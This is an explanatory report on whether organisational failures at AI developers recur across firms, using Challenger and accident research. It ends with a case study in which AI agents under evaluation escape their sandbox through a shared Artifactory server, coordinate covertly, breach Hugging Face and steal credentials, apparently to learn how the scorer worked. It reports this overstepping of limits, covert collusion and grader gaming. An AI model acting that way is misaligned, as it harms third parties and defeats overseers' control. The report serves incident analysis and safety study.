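# Organisational failures at AI developers and whether they recur across firms

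## What counts as an organisational failure at an AI developer

When an AI system causes harm, people often blame the leaders of the company that built it, calling them greedy or careless, and rival companies may say they would have done better. If these critics are right, replacing the leaders should largely solve the problem, and customers and governments can turn to another company in the meantime. Otherwise, the same kind of failure will probably happen again, under new leaders or at a competitor.

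This report is about frontier developers, the small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the ideas for judging their failures come from older industries, where sociologists and engineers have argued for decades about how much the people in charge contribute to disasters.

### Training, evaluation and release

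A developer first trains a model on a large body of text. It then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A *training environment* is a set of automatically scored tasks used in this second stage. One environment might hold a few thousand broken programs, each with tests that a correct fix would pass. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model that deletes the tests may score as well as one that fixes the program. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score, in training or in testing, without doing the task as intended.

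An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can or will do. Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. They often switch off some safeguards for the test, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. This can make an evaluation riskier than ordinary use, so developers run it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. The people who configure the sandbox's software and network settings can make mistakes. Developers usually release a model in stages, starting with a limited group of users, and keep monitoring it for problems afterwards.

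### Telling an organisational failure from other kinds

An *organisational failure* is an unsafe outcome to which a firm's decisions, incentives, staffing or flow of information contributed, beyond any technical fault.

Suppose that a model under evaluation reaches the internet through a gap in its sandbox and damages another company's server. This involves an organisational failure if the way the firm managed its work contributed to the event. For example, a tester may have reported the gap earlier but nobody had the job of closing it, or a manager may have dropped the second check of the settings to meet a release date. A bug that nobody had reason to suspect is a technical fault, an engineer's mistyped network setting is an individual's error, and opening the gap in order to attack the server is deliberate misuse.

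These categories overlap, since a typing mistake and a missing check can both contribute to the same accident. The definition is also broad, because with enough hindsight an investigator can find some decision that contributed to almost any accident. It therefore helps to ask more narrowly whether the firm had the information or means to prevent the harm and, if so, what kept it from using them. Having the information or means does not establish that anyone acted badly.

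An organisational failure need not involve a technical fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses that accidents can occur when every component works to its specification. One of its examples is a model that healthcare providers in the United States used to identify high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Black patients there spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

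### Three explanations, and what new leaders would change

The *leadership explanation* is the claim that an incident happened because the particular people in charge were greedy or careless. If it is correct, such incidents should become much rarer under careful successors, and they should be rare at firms that already have careful leaders.

According to the *shared-pressure explanation*, competition, funding and schedules push any firm in the same market towards the same failure. New leaders would inherit the same investors and rivals. They might do better for a while, but on this view the failures should keep returning until something relieves the pressure.

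According to the *task-difficulty explanation*, nobody yet knows how to do the work safely, so even a careful firm would fail. Replacing the leaders would then make little difference, and removing the competition would help only if researchers used the extra time to find a safe method. If shared pressure is the cause instead, a well-run firm's safety record should improve when it has an extra year without competitors, even if nobody learns anything new.

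A hard task, pressure and a careless leader can all partly explain the same incident. The task leaves little room for error, pressure removes what room there is, and the leader may not notice that it is gone.

### The amoral calculator

Scholars of corporate crime call the strong form of the leadership explanation the "amoral calculator" model. In this model, managers know that they are breaking a rule or endangering people, and they go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the penalty, weighted by the chance of incurring it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), takes the model from earlier work by Robert Kagan and John Scholz. Under this model, the obvious remedy is heavier punishment.

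The usual illustration of this model is the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw. An internal memo valued a human life at $200,000 and compared the cost of the likely deaths with the cost of a redesign, which was far higher. Ford kept building the car. But Vaughan reports that the main scholar of the case thought the executives might have seen the calculation as ordinary good business by the norms of their company and industry. Broader evidence for the model is thin. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. Most research of this kind relies on what people say after the event, which weakens the evidence both for and against the model.

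Vaughan developed her own alternative by studying the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* on January 28, 1986. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that she first took it for a typical case of misconduct by calculating managers. She changed her mind when she found in the archive that several actions the official inquiry had treated as rule violations had followed NASA's rules. She called what she found the *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because no disaster has followed it yet.

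### How *Challenger* came to launch

The Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections against the hot gas inside, the second as a backup to the first. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 test, before the first Shuttle flight, the joint opened under pressure, although it was designed to close. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later in 1986, found that engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979. It found no reply to either memo. The second Shuttle flight came back with an eroded O-ring in November 1981. In December 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the second ring could not count as a backup, but managers continued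 to cite it as one.

Damage then recurred, though most flights had none. After each case, Vaughan writes, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it, and showed by tests and calculation that the damage was within an acceptable margin. The next flights would go well. In March 1984 a review accepted some erosion because a ring with a deeper cut had held in the laboratory. Early in 1985, after the coldest launch yet, with the joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. A flight that April produced 0.171 inches of erosion in a related joint, more than twice the 0.070 inches that the newest model gave as the maximum possible. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then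 waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26 degrees at launch time the next morning. Testimony to the Presidential Commission allows a close reconstruction of the evening:

1. Thiokol's engineers, in Utah, told NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53 degrees, the limit of their experience.
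2. NASA managers attacked the reasoning. One said that he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch might ground the Shuttle until April.
3. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, had seen soot from the cold flight "jet black" between the rings. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not.
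4. Thiokol asked for five minutes offline and took about thirty. Two engineers went on objecting. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves.
5. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch. When NASA asked for further comments, nobody spoke. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level and did not mention it to the Shuttle programme manager when they talked later that night.

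*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail. They could not do so, and Lund said he did not notice the reversal until days afterwards. The flight records already contained the numbers that Boisjoly lacked. O-rings had suffered damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or warmer and on all four flights at 63 degrees or colder, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared the undamaged flights with the damaged ones.

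Vaughan attributes the long drift towards that night to a combination of three things. The engineers who worked on the boosters had come to share a belief, supported by data, that the risk was acceptable. NASA's wider culture required quantitative proof, attention to cost and schedule, and obedience to procedure all at once, so a hunch based on photographs of soot carried little weight, and people felt safe when they had followed every rule. The structure of the organisation also hid the trend, because the Shuttle had 60 million parts and senior reviewers knew about the boosters mostly what the booster team told them. Vaughan calls this last condition structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone concealing anything.

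The Commission judged Thiokol's managers more harshly than Vaughan, who calls their decision a mistake and not misconduct. It concluded that they reversed the company's position, at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". In both accounts the managers knowingly overruled their engineers, but the accounts differ on what the managers believed would happen. Testimony alone cannot settle this, because witnesses have a strong reason to deny that they expected a fatal accident. Vaughan has the better evidence on the earlier years, because she worked from a collection of more than 200,000 original documents, many of which NASA and its contractors wrote before the accident. The Commission's reading of the half hour that Thiokol spent offline remains possible, and Vaughan accepts that amoral calculation occurs in other cases.

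She is firmer about remedies. People should answer for harm, she writes, but if a firm dismisses the responsible manager and changes nothing else, the successor will make decisions under the same conditions. Her history also gives reason to qualify the word "leaders". Years earlier, NASA's top officials had won funding from Congress by promising that the Shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, which made each delay expensive. NASA was not an ordinary business, but it had to earn its budget, so *Organizational Risks*, a page in the AI Safety Book textbook, is too simple when it attributes *Challenger* to negligence and not competition.

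### Latent conditions and normal accidents

James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished the active failures of people at the controls from what he called latent conditions. These are weaknesses, such as thin staffing, unworkable procedures and poor tools, that designers and managers create, sometimes years before any harm results. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. In the *Challenger* case, for example, the Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Kroll and colleagues object that the model treats failure as random, which is a fair criticism where one cause, such as a tight schedule, can weaken several defences at once.

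Accident researchers also disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies combine complex interactions with tight coupling, so one failure spreads faster than operators can understand it. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because the design makes them inevitable, and he argued that extra safety devices can add to the complexity. High-reliability theorists, many of them at Berkeley, replied with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews did dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems, open reporting of errors and letting the person nearest the problem decide. Scott Sagan later tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons,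 which should have favoured the high-reliability side, and found enough near misses to lean towards Perrow. If Perrow's argument applies to frontier AI, a careful developer can make accidents less likely but can't rule them out.

### Four mechanisms at AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to frontier developers. They take four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failure, trace them through *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and argue that all four now operate together at AI companies.

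*Production pressure* makes safety work look like delay. It comes from competition among a handful of developers and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did for Lund. The claim is plausible, but it rests mostly on earlier writing about AI races. AI developers have no public archive like NASA's, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff argued for delay and lost.

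*False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. A developer releases a model that passed its evaluations, nothing terrible happens, and it becomes harder to raise the standard for the next, more capable model. But a short safe record is weak evidence, as the *Challenger* case shows. Mulloy recalled arguing that the Shuttle had already flown 24 times under the existing temperature rules. If the risk of disaster had been one in 25 on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have had a probability of about 38 per cent.

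*Structural secrecy* has the same meaning here as in Vaughan's work. Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, and a team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses may record them but have no power over the release. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left frontier developers and complained publicly that products came first. These accounts are valuable, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

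*Erosion of independent oversight* fits Boeing best. Boeing employees, acting for the American aviation regulator, did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers when they objected. AI developers likewise write, run and enforce most of the policies that are supposed to restrain them. "Erosion" is an odd word for AI, which never had a strong regulator to weaken, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call its governance embryonic. The practical effect may be similar, because the knowledge needed to check frontier models builds up mainly inside the firms that make them.

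On this account, a developer can complete all its safety processes and still drift without anyone acting in bad faith. That favours the shared-pressure explanation over the leadership one, but the paper acknowledges that its evidence is also consistent with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. It proposes a test, not yet run, that would use public documents to distinguish learning from drift. A developer is probably learning if it revises its safety policy when new safety findings appear, and probably drifting if the revisions follow competitors' moves and the language grows more permissive.

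A larger limit, which Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge, is that all three of their historical cases are disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure, because organisations that drifted for decades without an accident are left out of the sample. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, and take this as a sign that the problem is general. It also means that many organisations show these mechanisms in years when nothing goes badly wrong, so finding all four at an AI developer does not reveal how likely it is to cause a disaster.

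## What one firm's failure tells us about another firm

After an incident at one AI developer, people who work for its competitors, invest in them or buy from them can reassure themselves with a short argument:

1. Bad leaders caused the incident.
2. Other firms have better leaders.
3. So other firms are safe from this kind of incident.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that better leaders would have been enough to prevent the incident. A pessimist can argue the opposite, that every firm working on the task will eventually fail because the task is hard, but this argument also skips steps.

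### Did bad leaders cause the incident?

Anyone who judges an incident already knows how it ended, and that knowledge makes the earlier decisions look worse. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Over seven such pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Asked whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings,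 participants said no, but their own ratings showed the effect. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

Hindsight bias distorts judgements of probability. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people who learn how an event turned out think that outcome was likelier all along, and are largely unaware that their view has changed. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat this bias and outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, as independent effects. A critic of an AI developer may therefore overestimate how easily its managers could have foreseen a sandbox escape, and then mark them down again simply because it happened. Henriksen and Kaplan (2003), in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge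 and adaptive learning*, warn that an investigation anchored to the outcome can also miss why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010), in *Behind Human Error*, a book on accident research, report that telling people to guard against hindsight bias does little good. Having them explain how each of the other possible outcomes might have come about works better.

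A bad outcome can still be fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything that the physician knew, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. The public rarely knows that much after an incident at an AI developer, because only the firm knows what warnings its managers had. Baron and Hershey say that when people lack such information, it is reasonable to begin by suspecting a bad decision, as with Space Shuttle accidents. They add that outcomes are especially useful evidence when the decision makers have a motive to mislead whoever is judging them. So it can be reasonable to suspect a developer's leaders on the day of an incident, as long as people revise that suspicion in light of better evidence once a detailed account appears.

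People also tend to explain what others do by their character and to underrate their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. This makes a story that blames a reckless chief executive easier to believe than one that blames a schedule or confusing software. *Telling the wrong story*, a blog post about incidents, adds that people assume a big incident must have been caused by a big mistake, so they find an account in which nobody did anything wrong unbelievable.

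Comparing cases is a good way to tell whether a failure came from people's character or their circumstances. Woods and colleagues describe how, in 1943, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why crews of three types of American military aircraft often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Such mistakes were commonly labelled "pilot error". Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and, in most cases, nearly identical. On a fourth aircraft, the C-47, the controls were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made the mistake. Carelessness would have been a natural explanation if he had studied only one crew.

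Investigators can make a similar comparison without waiting for more accidents. Woods and colleagues recommend asking people who do the same job what they would have done with the information available at the time. After a sandbox escape, an investigator could show engineers from other developers the network settings and the earlier warnings, withhold the outcome, and ask whether they would have started the test. If most say yes, the firm's leaders were probably no more careless than leaders at other developers, though all of them may have been careless.

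### Do other firms have better leaders?

Outsiders rarely see how an AI developer's leaders make decisions, so they are tempted to infer good leadership from the absence of incidents, and then to cite that leadership as a reason to expect none.

The market may also select for the kind of leader the argument blames. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of money, and someone who proposes to wait for better safety methods will have trouble raising it. So the people who run frontier developers are mostly those whom investors expected to move fast, and a more cautious leader may not keep the job for long. If this is right, a leader's carelessness can help cause an incident, but rivals' leaders will probably be careless too, because they were selected under the same pressure.

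Selection gives a reason to expect the leaders of competing firms to resemble one another more than their public statements suggest, but it doesn't make them identical. A founder with a majority of the votes can overrule investors, and some customers will pay more for a careful supplier.

### The fire that "couldn't happen here"

Staff at a rival firm know more than the public does, but they have their own reasons to find an incident irrelevant. In *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), the physician Richard Cook and the engineering researcher David Woods described how people dismiss another organisation's accident by pointing to ways their own organisation differs. They had seen this at a high-technology manufacturer that called them in as consultants after a chemical fire. Woods and colleagues give a full account of the case.

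The fire broke out during maintenance on a machine in the plant's clean room. Safety systems shut off the flow of chemicals and put out the fire. Nobody was hurt, but the incident may have cost more than a million dollars. The company had one of the best safety records in its industry. It had detailed written procedures, and most work on the machine required two people.

When managers searched the company's files, they found that a very similar fire had occurred earlier that year at one of its plants in another country. The formal report had been slow to circulate, but the relevant staff at the second plant had heard about the first fire informally as soon as it happened, and had reviewed it. They decided that the same thing "couldn't happen here" because the other plant was abroad, had a slightly different model of the machine and used different systems for containing fires. The workers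 thought that their foreign colleagues must be less skilled, less motivated and less careful. After the second fire, workers on another shift in the same area of the plant said the same about the shift that had it. There was no evidence of a difference in skill, and one of the workers involved was among the better ones.

The company gave its own investigators a few days to finish. They found, for example, that the chemical lines were labelled outside the machine but not inside, where the maintenance took place, and the company quickly corrected this. Cook and Woods looked at how people did the work and found that workers often had to carry out several checklists at once and work out the order of the steps themselves. One worker in each pair was supposed to watch the other, but some procedures required one to read instructions from a computer screen while the other followed them, and others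 required them to stand on opposite sides of the machine. A more skilled pair would have faced the same problem. The company had also made fires so rare that many operators had never experienced one, which removed a source of caution.

One recommendation after the second fire was to produce and circulate reports faster. That would not have helped, because the people who needed to know about the first fire had learned of it immediately and disregarded it.

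This is a single case, and Cook and Woods studied it after the second fire, when the first was bound to look like a warning. Organisations also differ in ways that matter, so pointing out a difference is not always a mistake. A practical check is whether the difference affects the cause of the failure. A better system for containing fires limits how much burns, but it doesn't make a fire less likely to start during maintenance. Similarly, an AI developer that points to its safety-minded founder should be able to explain how the founder's views would have led someone to close the gap in the sandbox.

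### Would better leaders be enough?

Carelessness and difficulty can multiply each other's effects. In an invented example, a careful firm lapses on 1 per cent of its jobs and a careless firm on 5 per cent. One lapse in a thousand leads to an accident on an easy job, and one in five does on a hard job.

| | Chance of an accident per job, easy task | Chance of an accident per job, hard task |
|---|---|---|
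| Careful firm | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Careless firm | 0.005% | 1% |

On any given job, the careful firm doing the hard task is forty times as likely to have an accident as the careless firm doing the easy one. Over 500 jobs on the hard task, the careful firm has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident and the careless firm more than 99 per cent, so good leaders reduce the risk but do not make the firm safe. The table also shows why a hard task is a poor excuse for carelessness. Carelessness adds 0.8 percentage points of risk per job on the hard task and 0.004 points on the easy one, so careful leaders reduce the risk more when the task is hard.

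Leaders who want caution must also get a large organisation to practise it, which is difficult. Suppose a developer plans to build more capable models in steps and to stop if one looks dangerous. The signs of danger may be subtle, and the people best placed to notice them may be the ones whose project would have to stop. A pause also leaves hundreds of researchers waiting for instructions. If managers have no other work ready, some will carry on with the research the pause was meant to halt, and others may take their knowledge to a competitor. Engineers will also look for ways around day-to-day checks they think are pointless, and some of those checks are pointless. Even when a chief executive sincerely makes safety one of the firm's top priorities, the priorities ranked above it can take up everyone's time.

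Careful development is still possible. Leaders can decide in advance what would trigger a pause and what each team would do during it, and they can hire people who accept that a pause may happen. But the quality of a firm's leaders is a weak guide to its safety unless they have made these preparations.

### If the task is hard, will every firm fail?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that developing superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give the most severe version of the task-difficulty explanation. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "no one is in a position to do this safely", however cautious their engineering. Their reasons are that developers grow AI systems by training and do not design their inner workings, and that humanity would get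 only one real attempt with a system smarter than itself.

They also think AI companies are not even mildly cautious, and compare them with organisations that take danger seriously. American air traffic control handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades. Investigators may write nearly two hundred pages about a single accident. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a crewed launch will kill the crew. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, roughly 27 to 68 times NASA's limit.

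These figures are only roughly comparable. NASA's is a limit for one launch, while Amodei's is a forecast for a whole technology, including what other firms and governments do with it. Air traffic controllers can also learn from decades of accidents, an opportunity Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI developers will not get. NASA is also a questionable model of caution, because it launched *Challenger* after engineers had advised against it.

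The main limit of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, when applied to other incidents, is that it concerns systems more intelligent than any human. A developer that leaves a gap in a sandbox today has failed at something closer to ordinary computer security, which engineers know how to do fairly well. The two problems may overlap, for example if a model finds a gap that no human tester would have found. But someone can accept the whole argument about superhuman AI and still think a particular incident was easy to prevent.

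Even where nobody knows how to do a task safely, firms have choices that the pessimist's argument leaves out. A firm can decline the task. It may lose business to a less careful competitor, but it will not cause that accident itself. A firm that goes ahead can notice trouble sooner. If two developers have the same undiscovered gap in a sandbox, one might have software that constantly checks network traffic and stops a test within minutes of an unexpected connection, while the other learns about the connection a week later from the company whose server its model has damaged. A firm can also limit the damage in advance, for instance by ensuring that a model under test never has access to real passwords. Good leadership may therefore affect how long incidents last and how much harm they do more than whether they happen, so a comparison of firms should record all three.

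### How much one incident should change our minds

One firm's failure is a better predictor of another's if the firms share its cause. Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much new evidence should change a probability. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose a developer has had an incident and two explanations start out equally likely. Either the cause was specific to that firm, such as its leaders, or other firms share it, such as competitive pressure or a common training method. Also suppose that a rival has a 10 per cent chance of a similar incident over the next year if the cause was specific to the first firm, and a 60 per cent chance if it is shared. Before we know anything about the rival, its overall chance is the average of the two, 35 per cent.

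Now a rival has a similar incident, independently of the original one. The probability of a shared cause becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86 per cent.

The outlook for a third firm changes too. Its chance of an incident is now 0.86 × 60 per cent plus 0.14 × 10 per cent, or about 53 per cent. Other results follow in the same way:

| What happened at the rivals | Probability of a shared cause | Chance of an incident at another firm |
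|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 50% | 35% |
| One rival, no incident | 31% | 25% |
| One independent incident | 86% | 53% |
| Two independent incidents | 97% | 59% |

Another firm's chance of an incident, shown in the last column, can never exceed 60 per cent, because that is the chance when the cause is shared. Even if the evidence for a shared cause is strong, some firms may still avoid an incident.

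The estimate also depends heavily on the two chances we assumed. If a shared cause gave the rival only a 20 per cent chance of an incident, an incident there would raise the probability of a shared cause to 67 per cent instead of 86. Real investigators have no reliable figures for either chance, so they should distrust any precise answer.

Two incidents are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem if they involve the same contractor. Suppose two rivals hired the same company to set up their test environments, and any mistake it made would affect both. Once such a mistake causes an incident at the first rival, one at the second is nearly certain, whether or not the industry as a whole shares a deeper problem. The second incident therefore adds almost no evidence, and the probability of an industry-wide cause stays near 86 per cent instead of rising to 97. Even 86 may be too high, because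 the contractor's mistake might fully explain the first incident too. A contractor is a common cause only for its clients, so its mistake is an urgent warning to them but much weaker evidence about developers that set up their own test environments. This applies to some of the 2026 incidents, which involved a shared contractor.

An investigator also has to decide which incidents are similar enough to count as the same kind of failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. An investigator who classifies incidents by harm would treat the second accident as a repeat of the first, but one who classifies them by cause would not. The same problem arises when models from two developers reach the internet during a test,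 one because a contractor left a connection open and the other because the model found a flaw in the software.

### Which incidents become public

The calculation assumed that we know whether a rival has had an incident, but usually we know only whether it has disclosed one. Public databases of AI incidents contain what journalists have reported or what someone has chosen to submit, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, and most entries describe an event only in outline. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigators, who examine accidents at length and publish what they find. Recording more incidents would not in itself reduce risk, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues, and the analysis of their causes is still at an early stage in AI safety.

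Unequal disclosure can make the more careful firm look worse. One developer might have ten incidents in a year, search its records thoroughly and publish nine. Another might have twenty, barely search and publish three. A reader who compares only the published totals will prefer the second firm. If customers and politicians then punish the first, it will learn to search or publish less. Woods and colleagues describe a similar effect among workers, who report fewer incidents when they fear prosecution.

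Disclosures can also come in clusters. When one developer announces an incident, others may search their own records for something similar, so events that happened months apart can become public in the same week. These are still separate incidents, but the run of announcements doesn't mean the industry has suddenly become more dangerous.

Firms also differ in how many chances they have to fail. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 tests of powerful models and has five incidents, while another runs 100 tests and has two. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, 0.5 per cent against 2 per cent. A fair comparison requires the number of tests, the strength of the models and the safeguards in place, and outsiders lack most of this information. The rate can also mislead, because a firm that builds stronger models and tests them more often has chosen to take more risks, and its successful tests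 do not lessen the harm to people hurt in an accident.

Mandatory reporting could reduce these distortions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, would have committed signatories to give the authorities a root cause analysis and, as far as possible, the chain of events. Such reports help regulators compare firms, but they help competitors and the public only if published.

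Until then, a rival's silence is weaker evidence than an announcement. In the invented example, a year without an incident at one rival lowers the probability of a shared cause from 50 to 31 per cent. If that rival discloses only half of its incidents, whatever their cause, a year without an announcement lowers it only to about 42 per cent. An announcement still raises it from 50 to 86 per cent, because halving disclosure halves the chance of an announcement whether or not the cause is shared.

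## OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own models were responsible.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26, is the most detailed account of the company's decisions. OpenAI has reasons to describe its own failure kindly, but the report includes a dated list of events and several facts that embarrass the company, so it is a reasonable source for the order of events. It is a much weaker source for why people decided as they did.

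### The evaluation and the attack

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the tasks without its usual safeguards against dangerous hacking. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could use tools such as a command line and take many steps without a person directing it.

Every agent had its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial product that stores copies of software packages. OpenAI ran it on its own computers, and many sandboxes shared one installation and one login. Agents found they could leave messages for one another there. Later they found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, including some that its maker, JFrog, did not know about.

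OpenAI asked two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Between July 11 and 13, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and copied four private code repositories.

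Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had reached each answer honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

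### Late May: an internal team sees the problem

The incident began with a task that OpenAI had accidentally broken. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. On May 12, another agent, which needed a different missing file, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Agents that found such notes began writing their own, and by May 26 some of them had used Artifactory to get online.

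Around that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom, if anyone, it told, or why the activity continued. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that the team decided not to interfere or tell anyone more senior. That may be right, but OpenAI's wording is also consistent with the team having reported the problem to a manager who did nothing.

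Either way, someone at OpenAI knew about the leak in the sandbox more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The task-difficulty explanation is weak here because, although agents that organise themselves are new, restricting a network route that staff have watched an agent use is ordinary security work. The strong form of the leadership explanation would require that top executives knew, and there is no sign that they did. The episode looks more like what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which one group holds a fact that another group needs.

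Staff could have closed the gap in May, and the delay probably also made the models' behaviour worse by July. While agents could still use the message board and the leak, OpenAI was training the research model that later drove most of the attack. OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels, which made it easier for the agents to think of using Artifactory that way during the evaluation.

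### June 27: the run continues

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

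This decision, which Axios reported prominently in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), looks very bad in hindsight but may have looked less bad that day. ExploitGym tests hacking, so an alert about hacking could have seemed to show that the test was working. A responder would have had to notice that the agents were attacking OpenAI's own equipment instead of their assigned targets, and understand why that mattered.

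The on-call staff may also have been unsure of their authority. In the action plan at the end of its technical report, OpenAI promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a run, which suggests that the rules were unclear in June. Someone on call who doubts their authority to stop an expensive run will want proof of danger first. The engineers at Thiokol faced a similar demand for proof the night before *Challenger* launched.

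Shared pressure could explain the decision, since stopping a run loses time and money. But OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, and no public evidence shows that anyone mentioned a deadline on June 27. An investigator could show the same alert and findings to on-call engineers at other developers and ask what they would do, as Woods and colleagues recommend. If most would have let the run continue, replacing OpenAI's responders or their managers would not have helped much.

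### July 5 to 7: a repair and a restart

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. When responders looked into the outage on July 5, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control. The responders took the service offline the same day. By the end of July 6 they had rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the routes the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

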